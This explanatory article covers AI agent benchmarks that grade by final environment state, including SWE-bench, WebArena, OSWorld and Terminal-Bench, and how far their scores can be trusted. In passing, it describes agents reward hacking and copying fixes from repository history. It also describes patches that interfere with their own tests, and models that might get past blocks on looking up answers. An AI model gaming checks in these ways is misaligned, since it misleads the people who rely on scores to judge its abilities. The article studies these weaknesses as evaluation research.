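# Benchmarks that grade AI agents by the state they leave behind, and how far their scores can be trusted

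## From grading text to checking what an agent has done

An environment-state benchmark tests AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a job over many steps. It gives the agent a task in working software, then runs a program that checks the software for the required result. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The best-known benchmarks of this kind are *SWE-bench* (2023), with 2,294 tasks drawn from real problem reports in Python code repositories; *WebArena*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), which uses self-hosted websites; *OSWorld*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), which uses a virtual desktop computer; and *AgentBench* (2023), which covers eight different environments.

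AI companies cite scores from these benchmarks as evidence of what their models can do. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably a pass means that the agent finished the task. Benchmarks adopted final-state checks because earlier grading methods had failed.

### Grading by resemblance

The older way to grade a model's output is to compare it with an answer that a person wrote in advance. For *SQuAD*, a reading test, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 questions, each answered by a stretch of words from a passage. Tests like this usually report two measures, exact match and F1. *ReCoRD* (2018) defines exact match as the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers, and F1 as the overlap in words between prediction and reference, ignoring their order. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) gives human performance on the original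 SQuAD test as 82.3 on exact match and 91.2 on F1. Even with answers this short, some of what exact match counts as human error is presumably slightly different wording.

Longer outputs make the trouble worse, and translation is the classic case. The standard automatic measure of translation quality is BLEU, introduced by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002). It counts the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with human reference translations, and penalises translations that are too short. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, called this penalty a "cheating detector" and acknowledged that any text has many correct translations. BLEU allows for some of them by accepting several references. In early results, BLEU had a correlation of 0.99 with human judgement on Chinese-to-English translation.

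Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, then showed that BLEU can score bad translations too high and good ones too low. In one example, an 18-word machine translation shares ten two-word sequences with the references. If the sentence is cut wherever two neighbouring words match no reference pair, the pieces can be shuffled without losing a match. This gives at least (18 − 10)! = 40,320 orderings with a similar score, most of them gibberish. Another system wrote "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott" and got no credit for the paraphrase, although two human judges gave the sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers had edited its output. Without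 it, the R² between BLEU and the human adequacy scores rises from 0.14 to 0.87, which suggests that BLEU worked reasonably well among systems built alike but failed on the one that worked differently.

### Running the code, replaying the clicks

Computer programs are as hard to grade by resemblance as translations are, but a grader can run them. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) noted that equivalent programs with different implementations get low BLEU scores, and proposed checking whether the translated function returns the same outputs as the reference for the same inputs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of grading to code that a model writes from a description. Their HumanEval set has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (a unit test is a small program that runs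 the code on a known input and checks the result). They also computed BLEU scores for the same outputs and plotted them for four random problems. The scores of working and broken programs overlapped heavily, so a rise in BLEU need not mean more working programs.

A program passes if it behaves properly on the inputs tested, even if it misbehaves on others. Seven or eight tests per problem can miss such errors.

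An agent on a website is harder to grade because it takes a series of actions. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired crowdworkers to carry out tasks on 137 real websites, and kept 2,350 of the recorded action sequences together with snapshots of the pages. The model is given a saved page and the correct actions up to that point, and has to predict the next one. A step counts as correct only if the model picks the right element and the right operation, and a task counts as correct only if every step is. The model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks.

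Some of that gap may have come from the measure rather than the model. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that an action missing from the recording ends the task at once, even if it belongs to another valid route. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) tested agents on the same 90 tasks against the recordings and on live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had finished the task. Success was substantially higher on the live sites. GPT-4 had matched far fewer recorded steps than FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller fine-tuned model, but it came out 4.4 percentage points ahead on completed tasks. That lead amounts to about four tasks, so the reversal is suggestive at best, but it would make sense if fine-tuning had taught the smaller model the habits of the people who made the recordings.

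The remaining step was to grade the result of an agent's actions rather than the actions themselves. Zhou and colleagues argued that a grader should check whether the result achieves the goal, because complex tasks nearly always have several valid solutions. Xie and colleagues made the same argument about desktop tasks, where grading against a recorded demonstration wrongly penalises alternative solutions. Grading results requires software that responds to whatever the agent does, including actions no annotator thought of. Saved pages can't do that, so these benchmarks come with whole websites and virtual machines.

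### The parts of a benchmark

The environment is the software the agent acts in, such as a code repository in a container (an isolated, reproducible bundle of software), a hosted website or a virtual desktop. Every attempt at a task begins from a fixed initial state, such as a particular set of files, user accounts or shop orders. Zhou and colleagues supply scripts that reset their websites to this state, so that one agent's changes don't affect the next agent's attempt. Xie and colleagues try to start tasks midway, with software already open, because that is often when people want help.

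A language model on its own only produces output, usually text. The scaffold is the code around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and the model receives the result. The model and scaffold together make up the agent, and a benchmark score measures the two together. The evaluation harness is separate software that sets up the environment, runs the agent and calls the checker. The checker, also called the verifier, evaluator or grader, is the program that decides pass or fail from the final state. The trajectory, or transcript, is the full record of the agent's actions and observations in one attempt. Most tasks also need a reference solution, a human-written answer that ships with the task and that code benchmarks often call the gold patch. As Anthropic explains, it is used to prove that the task is solvable and that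 the checker accepts at least one correct answer. Checkers no longer compare the agent's work with it word for word.

In symbols, each action turns the current state of the environment into a new one, until the agent stops and leaves a final state $s$. The checker is a function $c(s)$ that equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the agent attempts $N$ tasks and leaves final states $s_1, \dots, s_N$, its score is the average

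$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(s_i).$$

In practice, some benchmarks give partial credit. Some tasks also ask for a written answer, which one can treat as part of the final state. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), for example, describes success on WebArena as depending on the final state, the answer or both. WebArena's own definition also lets the checker look at intermediate states.

In the simple form, though, $c$ depends only on $s$. Two trajectories that end in the same state get the same verdict, whether the agent worked out the solution, stumbled on it or copied it. This allows agents to take different routes, which matching recorded clicks did not, but it also means the checker cannot detect routes that should disqualify a run.

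### Wrong verdicts and unearned passes

A false pass is a run that the checker accepts although the agent did not do the task properly, and a false fail is a run that it rejects although the agent did. Anthropic reports a case that looks like a false fail on τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the checker failed the run. That verdict is wrong only if the task was to serve the customer, and whoever wrote the airline's policy might disagree that it was. Measuring either kind of error therefore requires a standard for doing the task properly that is independent of the checker.

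*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the terms outcome validity and task validity in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist. A benchmark has outcome validity if the checker's verdict agrees with whether the agent did the task. It has task validity if an agent with the ability the task is meant to test can solve it, and an agent can solve it only by using that ability. An impossible task therefore lacks task validity. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research, uses both terms. It keeps its agents away from the held-out test data to protect task validity, and has a separate agent compute the scores to protect outcome validity.

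Suppose an agent asked to fix a bug finds the maintainers' own fix in a later part of the repository's history and copies it. The bug is gone and the checker correctly accepts the result, so outcome validity is intact, but the run provides almost no evidence about whether the agent can fix bugs. This is an unearned pass, one that does not reflect the intended ability, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Here it came from answer access, the agent's ability to reach the solution or the hidden tests during the run. It can also come from memorisation, also called contamination, where the model learned about the tasks or solutions in training. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the setup instead of doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, list the risk that agents use their tools to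 cheat as one of the new difficulties of testing agents.

### When errors cancel, and when they don't

False passes and false fails push the score in opposite directions, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let $p$ be the true success rate, the share of runs in which the agent properly does the task. Let $f$ be the false-fail rate, the share of those good runs that the checker rejects, and $g$ the false-pass rate, the share of the remaining runs that it accepts. A run can earn a pass in two ways. With probability $p$ the agent does the task, and the checker then accepts with probability $1 - f$. With probability $1 - p$ the agent does not do it, and the checker accepts anyway with probability $g$. Adding the two gives

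$$\text{observed rate} = p(1 - f) + (1 - p)g.$$

Epidemiologists have long used this relation to estimate from an imperfect test how common a disease is, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

If $p$ = 60%, $f$ = 10% and $g$ = 15%, then in 100 runs the agent does the task 60 times, and the checker wrongly rejects 6 of those runs and wrongly accepts 6 of the other 40. It therefore records 54 + 6 = 60 passes, which matches the true rate of 60%, even though 12 of the 100 verdicts are wrong and one pass in ten is false. Something similar happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether the items that AI recommenders name are in a catalogue. Its automated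 judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

Subtracting $p$ from the observed rate leaves $g - p(f + g)$, which is zero only when $p = g/(f + g)$. With the error rates above, that is 0.15/0.25, or 60%. The observed rate equals $p$ in the example because $p$ there is exactly 60%. The score is too high for any agent whose $p$ is below 60% and too low for any agent above it. The table applies the formula to four imaginary agents, starting with the one in the example.

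| Agent | True rate $p$ | False-fail rate $f$ | False-pass rate $g$ | Observed rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 15% | 60% | 12% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 15% | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 15% | 82.5% | 10.5% |
| D | 55% | 10% | 30% | 63% | 19% |

The checker has the same error rates for agents A, B and C. Their scores are in the right order, but the gaps between them shrink to three quarters of their true size because every difference in $p$ is multiplied by $1 - f - g$. Agent D completes fewer tasks than A but scores higher, because the checker passes a larger share of its failures.

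The false-pass rate $g$ depends on both the checker and the agent, and even a small gap in the tests can make it differ between agents. A test suite that overlooks one edge case will still catch nearly all the failures of an agent whose code mostly crashes, so $g$ is close to zero. If another agent's code goes wrong only on that edge case, most of its failures will pass.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured such differences for language models acting as judges. When one judge graded answers to biology questions, the quantity $1 - f - g$ was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, a difference well beyond chance. On mathematics questions, the two models were 0.3 percentage points apart, but the same judge's raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction. The algebra also applies to state checkers, but these figures do not,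 because a program that runs tests won't share a language model's biases.

One can also solve the formula for $p$ and correct the score:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - g}{1 - f - g}.$$

To use this correction, somebody has to estimate $f$ and $g$ by examining runs by hand. Lee and colleagues give an example with $f$ = 10%, $g$ = 30% and an observed rate of 30%, which corrects to a true rate of zero. Even with unlimited test runs, narrowing the uncertainty in that example to a 10-point interval takes about 200 hand-labelled examples. With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In the catalogue audit, where one estimate rested on three labels, three of four corrected rates were below zero. Reusing one agent's error rates for another saves labour, but Fiedler found a case in which correcting a comparison this way put the worse model ahead with high confidence.

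## How repository and terminal benchmarks check an agent's work

The error rates $f$ and $g$ depend largely on where a checker's tests come from. In SWE-bench, the maintainers of software projects wrote the tests for their own use, to confirm a particular change to their code.

### How a merged fix becomes a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share and maintain code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Programmers propose changes to the code in pull requests, many of which add tests, and maintainers merge the changes they accept. A merged pull request that resolves an issue and adds tests therefore supplies most of what a benchmark needs: a description of a problem, a solution that the maintainers accepted, and tests that the solution passes.

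*SWE-bench* started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the 11,407 that were merged, resolved an issue and changed test files. It then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the fix, and kept only those where at least one test went from failing to passing. It also tried to exclude candidates whose tests call a function or class that only the fix introduces, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

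A script splits each merged change into two patches. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path become the test patch, and all other edits become the gold patch. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood just before the fix, but neither patch. The repositories it has to search average 438,000 lines of code, and the gold patch adds or removes an average of 33 lines.

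To grade an attempt, the harness returns the repository to its original state, installs the software, adds the test patch and then applies the agent's patch. If the agent's patch doesn't apply, the harness tries a simple formatting repair, and the attempt scores zero if that fails too. Once the patch applies, the harness runs the tests and compares the results with two lists from the earlier trial of the gold patch. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so they check whether the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check whether the agent broke anything that worked before. The harness ignores tests that fail even with the gold patch.

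The agent has to pass every test on both lists. Write $F$ for the set of fail-to-pass tests and $P$ for the set of pass-to-pass tests, and let $r_t(s)$ be 1 if test $t$ passes on the final code $s$, and 0 if it fails or never runs. The checker is then a product:

$$c(s) = \prod_{t \in F \cup P} r_t(s).$$

Because a single zero makes the whole product zero, adding tests can only lower the false-pass rate $g$, but it can raise the false-fail rate $f$. Suppose each test independently has a 0.1% chance of failing a good patch for an irrelevant reason. With 52 tests, $f$ is $1 - 0.999^{52}$, or about 5%.

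Fifty-two is a realistic number, because the median task has 51 tests that check existing behaviour. But in 60% of tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the agent has resolved the issue.

### A worked example from Django

One Django task is small enough to follow from start to finish. Django lets a website check logins in several ways, each handled by a component called an authentication backend. The standard backend looks up the username in the database and checks the password. Augustin reported in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that this backend still queries the database when it receives no username or password, which can happen when a visitor logs in by another method. It searches for a user without a username, although every user must have one, and runs the password hasher, which takes a lot of computation.

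The hashing does have a purpose in other cases. When someone enters a username that doesn't exist, Django runs the hasher anyway, so that an attacker can't tell from the response time which usernames are real. Augustin argued that this concern doesn't extend to logins meant for a different backend, which runs different code and takes a different time regardless. The maintainers agreed and merged a fix that inserts two lines just before the database query:

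```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

This is the gold patch. (GPT-5.2 could reproduce it from a short hint, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows.)

The login fails with or without the fix, so a test has to check that the wasted work no longer happens. Django's own test, in the later copy that forms Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, attempts a login with no credentials, with only a username, and with only a password. Each time it requires zero database queries and zero calls to a hasher that counts its calls. Older tests in the same file check behavior that must not change, namely that a user with the right password can log in and that Django runs the hasher once whether or not the username exists.

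One can work out from the code how these tests would treat different patches.

| Patch | New test | Older tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fails: the query still happens | Pass | Fail |
| Return early only if the username is missing | Fails: a username alone still triggers a query | Pass | Fail |
| Refuse every login at once | Passes | Fail: valid users can't log in | Fail |
| Gold patch, but without the extra hashing for unknown usernames | Passes | Fail: the hasher runs zero times, not once | Fail |
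| Gold patch | Passes | Pass | Pass |

A patch that refuses every login passes the new test because it never accesses the database. It fails only the pass-to-pass tests. The patch that covers only a missing username does what the issue's title describes but still fails. That seems fair here, because the body of the issue proposes the two-part condition, but an agent would not have had that information if Augustin had written only the title.

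The new test also has a gap. None of its three logins uses an empty password, so it can't distinguish the gold patch from one that treats an empty password as missing.

### How developers selected SWE-bench Verified

Other tasks are less fair than the Django one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task based on an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, about a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass, a solution must raise a deprecation warning that the issue never mentions, and the warning must use the exact wording the maintainers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see.

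To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers who knew Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the issue left unspecified, and again on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale, or flagged another major problem.

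This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with many tasks flagged for both. OpenAI selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks. It included as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random.

Taking the harshest of three ratings catches more flawed tasks but also discards more sound ones. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags a sound task 10% of the time and overlooks a flaw 30% of the time. If the reviewers err independently, the rule discards $1 - 0.9^3$ = 27% of sound tasks and lets through only $0.3^3$ = 2.7% of flawed ones. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so more than 2.7% of flawed tasks would get through. OpenAI described the filter as probably overzealous.

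Both scales measure unfairness to the agent. Reviewers could mention in a free-text field that tests were too easy to satisfy, but they did not rate each task on this. The selection should therefore have reduced false fails much more than false passes.

With the best of several open-source scaffolds, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase is because Verified has an easier mix of tasks, with only 45 of the 500 expected to take a developer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks that the reviewers had rated equally difficult, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible. OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers also rebuilt the harness around containers, because faulty setups had caused some patches to fail regardless of their quality.

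### What SWE-Bench Pro changes

SWE-bench Verified still consists mostly of short tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) found that 161 of its 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Their own benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, built at the data company Scale AI, excludes such small edits. Its reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, more than three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench.

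SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks. The scores that companies quote usually come from the 731 public ones, which involve Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Another 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups. Scale AI keeps the remaining 858 secret so it can later check whether models have become tuned to the public set.

According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, its tasks start from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) rather than from issues. A pair qualifies if the later version fixes a bug or adds a feature, makes new tests pass and leaves other tests passing. The grading rule is the same as SWE-bench's. Scale AI's engineers ran the reference solution several times to find flaky tests, whose results vary between runs, and human reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

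The larger difference is in what the agent is told before it starts. OpenAI's reviewers threw out vague tasks, whereas Scale AI had people fill in the missing information. Each of Scale AI's tasks has a rewritten problem statement and a list of requirements, such as the web addresses that a new feature must respond to. If the tests call particular functions or classes, an interface description gives their names, so a good solution is less likely to fail because the agent chose different ones.

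The people who wrote the requirements consulted the tests, so the agent gets a fuller account of what the tests check than programmers usually get from a bug report. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that their scores reflect how well a model carries out a detailed specification, not how well it resolves an ambiguous one.

### Terminal-Bench and the state of a whole container

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder containing an instruction, an environment built with the container software Docker, and a test script. According to Terminal-Bench's launch announcement, every task also has a human-verified solution. People wrote the tasks by hand instead of extracting them from a project's history. The first release had 80 tasks, including data analysis, network configuration and playing games.

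In Vals AI's example task, the agent has to train a fastText model, a small text classifier. The test script for such tasks examines the container as the agent left it, because the agent's work may be a file, a running server or a changed setting rather than a patch that the harness can collect. For a classifier, the script could load the finished model and measure its accuracy on texts the agent never saw.

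The instruction and the tests sometimes don't match, although they should fit together better than an issue and a maintainer's tests do, because people write both for the same purpose. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release note for version 2.1 lists repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In one task, the instruction specified the database system PostgreSQL, but the tests expected output from Spark SQL, a different system.

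Later versions are longer and more varied. The Terminal-Bench note on version 3.0 describes networks of several containers and more work outside programming. Version 4.0, released in August 2026, has 66 tasks after the team removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, and two more had solutions that had become public. The team counts a task as too easy only if every model in the latest generation solves it in all five attempts.

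### First scores and latest scores

The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search chose the files it read, and it had to write a patch in one attempt without running any code, so it was not working as an agent. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the gold patch edits, it solved 4.8%. By August 2024 the best agents solved 20%.

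| Benchmark | First or early score | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2, 2023) | 20% (best agent, August 2024; Verified then replaced it) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% (GPT-5, 2025) | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench | 52% (Warp, original version, June 2025) | 71.2% (Copilot Fusion, version 4.1, November 2026) |

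Anthropic reported the June 2026 figures, and R&D World (2026) compiled them. The early Terminal-Bench score comes from the benchmark's *News* page, and the latest from the leaderboards in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. These two scores are not comparable because the tasks differ. On the older version 2.1, GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4%, and Anthropic reported 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after an audit found flawed tests and memorised solutions. Four months later the top score was 95.5%. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after judging about 30% of its public tasks broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

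Some of the rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores may come from changes in how people run the test. Scale Labs reports a launch score of 23.3% for GPT-5, while Deng and colleagues report 41.8% at its high reasoning setting, using the same public tasks and scaffold.

### The assumptions behind a pass

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro judge every fix using tests written for one particular fix. A maintainer who writes such a test has usually seen that fix already, and so has little reason to allow for other names or wording. As the scikit-learn warning shows, this causes correct fixes to fail. The maintainer also has little reason to test for mistakes that the original fix doesn't make, though another programmer's or an agent's fix may make them. Terminal-Bench is less exposed to this problem because its test writers have other people's solutions in mind, though they too have to imagine them.

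The design also assumes that the agent has not seen the answer and cannot look it up, but the fix for every SWE-bench task was on a public website before the benchmark existed. *SWE-bench* checks for signs of copying by comparing older and newer tasks. When given the relevant files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones, and the paper treats the small gap as a promising sign. With so few tasks solved, the comparison could not have detected much, and the models tested had no tools for looking anything up.

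For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues chose public projects with copyleft licences, which generally oblige anyone who distributes software built on the code to share the source on the same terms. They expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Even if it does, it only makes it less likely that a model has memorised a task's fix. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reported in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that an agent could also look up the fix, because the original setup left the project's full history in the agent's copy of the repository. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub for its own tests, but warned that more capable models might find ways around these measures.

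A pass also means little if the agent can influence the grading. SWE-bench limits this by carrying over only the agent's patch, so the agent's other changes to its environment have no effect. But the tests have to run the patched code, and in Python a test normally runs in the same process as the code it checks, so a patch can interfere with the test itself. Terminal-Bench separates the agent from the grading even less. Its tests stay hidden until the agent finishes, but the test script then runs in the container where the agent worked and relies on programs and settings that the agent could have changed.

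## How web, desktop and database benchmarks check an agent's work

SWE-bench uses tests from each project's maintainers. Tasks such as finding a customer's email address in an online shop or tidying a spreadsheet column had no existing tests, so the designers of web, desktop and database benchmarks have to decide for each task which part of the final state to check and what to compare it with.

### WebArena: matching answers and inspecting pages

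WebArena has six websites: an online shop, the shop's management pages, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues built them from open-source software and filled them with data from real sites. They produced WebArena's 812 tasks from 241 templates by changing details, such as which site to use, so many of the tasks differ only in those details.

Some tasks ask for information, and the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. The strictest method is exact match. If the task is to name the customer with the most cancellations, the agent must answer "Samantha Jones", and a full sentence containing the name would fail. A looser method, must-include, looks for certain strings anywhere in the answer. When the task gives a phone number and asks whose it is, the answer must contain "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", so a list of all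 the shop's customers and their email addresses would also pass.

For answers with no standard form, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the agent's answer means the same as the stored one, a method they call fuzzy match. For example, an agent comparing walking and driving times can write "2h58min" or "2:58", but it must not swap the two times. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at this in their tests. *Surfer 2* (2025) instead used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, so its WebArena results come from a slightly different checker.

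Other tasks require the agent to reach a page or change something on a site. The checker runs a locator, a small program that finds the relevant content by querying the site's database, calling its API (an interface for other programs) or reading part of a page. It then looks for required keywords in that content. One task is to post a question about "whether I need a car in NYC". The checker finds the newest post and requires "/f/nyc" in its address and "a car in NYC" in its text. A post offering to sell a car in NYC would pass, while a question about needing a car in New York would fail. The second error is more likely because few agents would misread the task badly enough to make the first, though the quotation marks in the task reduce the risk by steering agents towards the exact phrase.

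Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop lists no contact number, so an agent asked to find it should answer "N/A". The published success rates imply that 36 tasks are like this. When told to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 passed 28 of these and 67 of the other 776, so nearly three in ten of its passes came from giving up. It also gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks, so those 28 passes are poor evidence that it could tell possible tasks from impossible ones. Without the instruction, it passed 16 of the impossible tasks and 101 of the others, and its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

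That 14.41% was the best score in the first experiments. Five computer science graduate students scored 78.24% on a sample of 170 tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the task, giving an incomplete answer or not finishing the work. Xie and colleagues later gave 100 WebArena tasks to computer science students, who scored 88%. The measured gap between an agent and people on WebArena therefore differs by almost ten points depending on which human score is used.

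### OSWorld: one task from setup to verdict

WebArena's designers controlled the websites and could query their databases. On a desktop, each program stores its state in its own way, and some state exists only on the screen.

One OSWorld task gives the agent a spreadsheet with a column of names, some repeated, and asks it to copy each name once into another column, keeping the original order. A configuration file written for the task controls every stage of the run. The harness restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, copies the spreadsheet onto it and opens the file in LibreOffice Calc, a free equivalent of Excel. The agent then works with mouse and keyboard until it declares it has finished or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the first experiments.

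Grading starts with post-processing, which prepares the machine for inspection. For a spreadsheet, this can include saving the file, because unsaved edits exist only in the program's memory. An agent that forgot to save may therefore pass, although a user who closed the window would lose the work. A getter function then copies the spreadsheet out of the virtual machine, and another getter can fetch a reference spreadsheet from the cloud. An evaluator function compares the two files. If a task requires only a particular setting, such as frozen rows, the evaluator can read that setting from the file without a reference.

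This procedure doesn't work for other programs. To check whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, a getter has to connect to the running Chrome browser and read its cookies. Thunderbird, an email program, keeps its settings in a profile folder and encrypts some account details, which Xie and colleagues decrypted with a reverse-engineering tool. A half-written email may not be in any file yet, so the getter reads the open window through the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen made for tools such as screen readers. For the code editor VS Code, Xie and colleagues wrote an extension that reports the program's internal settings. For the image editor GIMP, they compare picture files or read the program's configuration.

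Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for 369 tasks. By their count, WebArena has five and *AgentBench* seven. Each function grades fewer than three tasks on average, so a bug in one usually affects only a few tasks, but auditing the benchmark requires reading far more than a handful of functions. The grading code took about two hours per task to write and examine. For each task, two people who had not written it also tried to complete it, and the team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. The team still expected more adversarial testing to uncover further false passes and false fails.

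Some correct answers change over time. If a task depends on someone's current citation count, the getter looks it up on the live web during grading. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live data. If a website changes its layout or blocks the getter, a successful run can be graded as a failure.

OSWorld also has 30 impossible tasks, many of them requests for features the software lacks. An agent passes these by declaring failure, so an agent that always declared failure would score 8.1%. The best agent in the first experiments scored 12.24%, and computer science students who had not used the software before scored 72.36%.

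In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version that addressed more than 300 issues. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on it and Intelligence-Indeed Agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Both scores are well above the students' 72.36%, but the students worked on the unrepaired tasks in unfamiliar software. Regular users of that software might score higher.

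AndroidWorld provides a reproducible environment on an emulated phone. Specialised agents have reached a similar ceiling on the benchmark's simpler, single-app tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

### OSWorld 2.0: credit for part of a long job

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators wrote 108 tasks with a median time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, reading amounts from receipts, tracing orders through email and bank records, reacting to a message that arrives partway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. A language model plays the user, working from a fixed set of facts. The websites are self-hosted, as in WebArena, so the checker can read their data and their layout doesn't change.

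With a single pass-or-fail verdict on a job of this length, an agent that missed only the last step would get the same zero as one that did nothing. OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average. The checker examines all of them in the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. The benchmark's partial score averages the credit earned on each task. Epoch AI explains that the binary score counts only tasks on which every checkpoint passes.

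Checker errors that reject good work lower the binary score much more than the partial score. If a task has 27 checkpoints, each with an independent 1% chance of rejecting good work, a flawless run loses one percentage point of partial score on average but fails the binary check $1 - 0.99^{27}$ of the time, or about 24%. However, the partial score also gives credit for work that is useless to the person who asked for it, such as an expense claim that the agent filled in correctly but never submitted.

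In the paper's experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists Claude Opus 5 with a partial score of 77.67% and a binary score of 44.33%. On the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 got a higher partial score at "xhigh" effort than at "high" (73.11% against 68.92%) but completed fewer tasks (33.33% against 36.89%). The difference in completed tasks is only about four out of 108, so it could be chance.

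Before releasing the tasks, XLANG Lab looked for checkers that would pass wrong work or fail correct work. A coding agent wrote tests of the scoring rules, two people completed each task, and several leading AI agents attempted it to reveal solutions the task's author had not foreseen. For example, a checker might pass a driving route when the task asks for the shortest walking route, because it looks only at the stops along the way. Another might deduct points from correct work over harmless formatting. Where the lab could list the acceptable results, it loosened the comparison. Otherwise it made the instruction more specific or dropped the task.

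Some checkpoints still need a language model as judge, for example to decide whether an email suits its context. These checkpoints account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of any one task. Their share of the binary score may be larger, since failing one of them can fail the entire task. The judge answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist, and the designers tested each prompt on correct results and on wrong ones that looked similar.

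### τ-bench: one correct database

OSWorld needs many evaluation functions partly because its tasks can end in many acceptable ways. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using tasks that have only one correct final database. The agent handles customer service, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. It talks to a customer played by GPT-4, follows a written policy, and uses tools that read or change the company's records.

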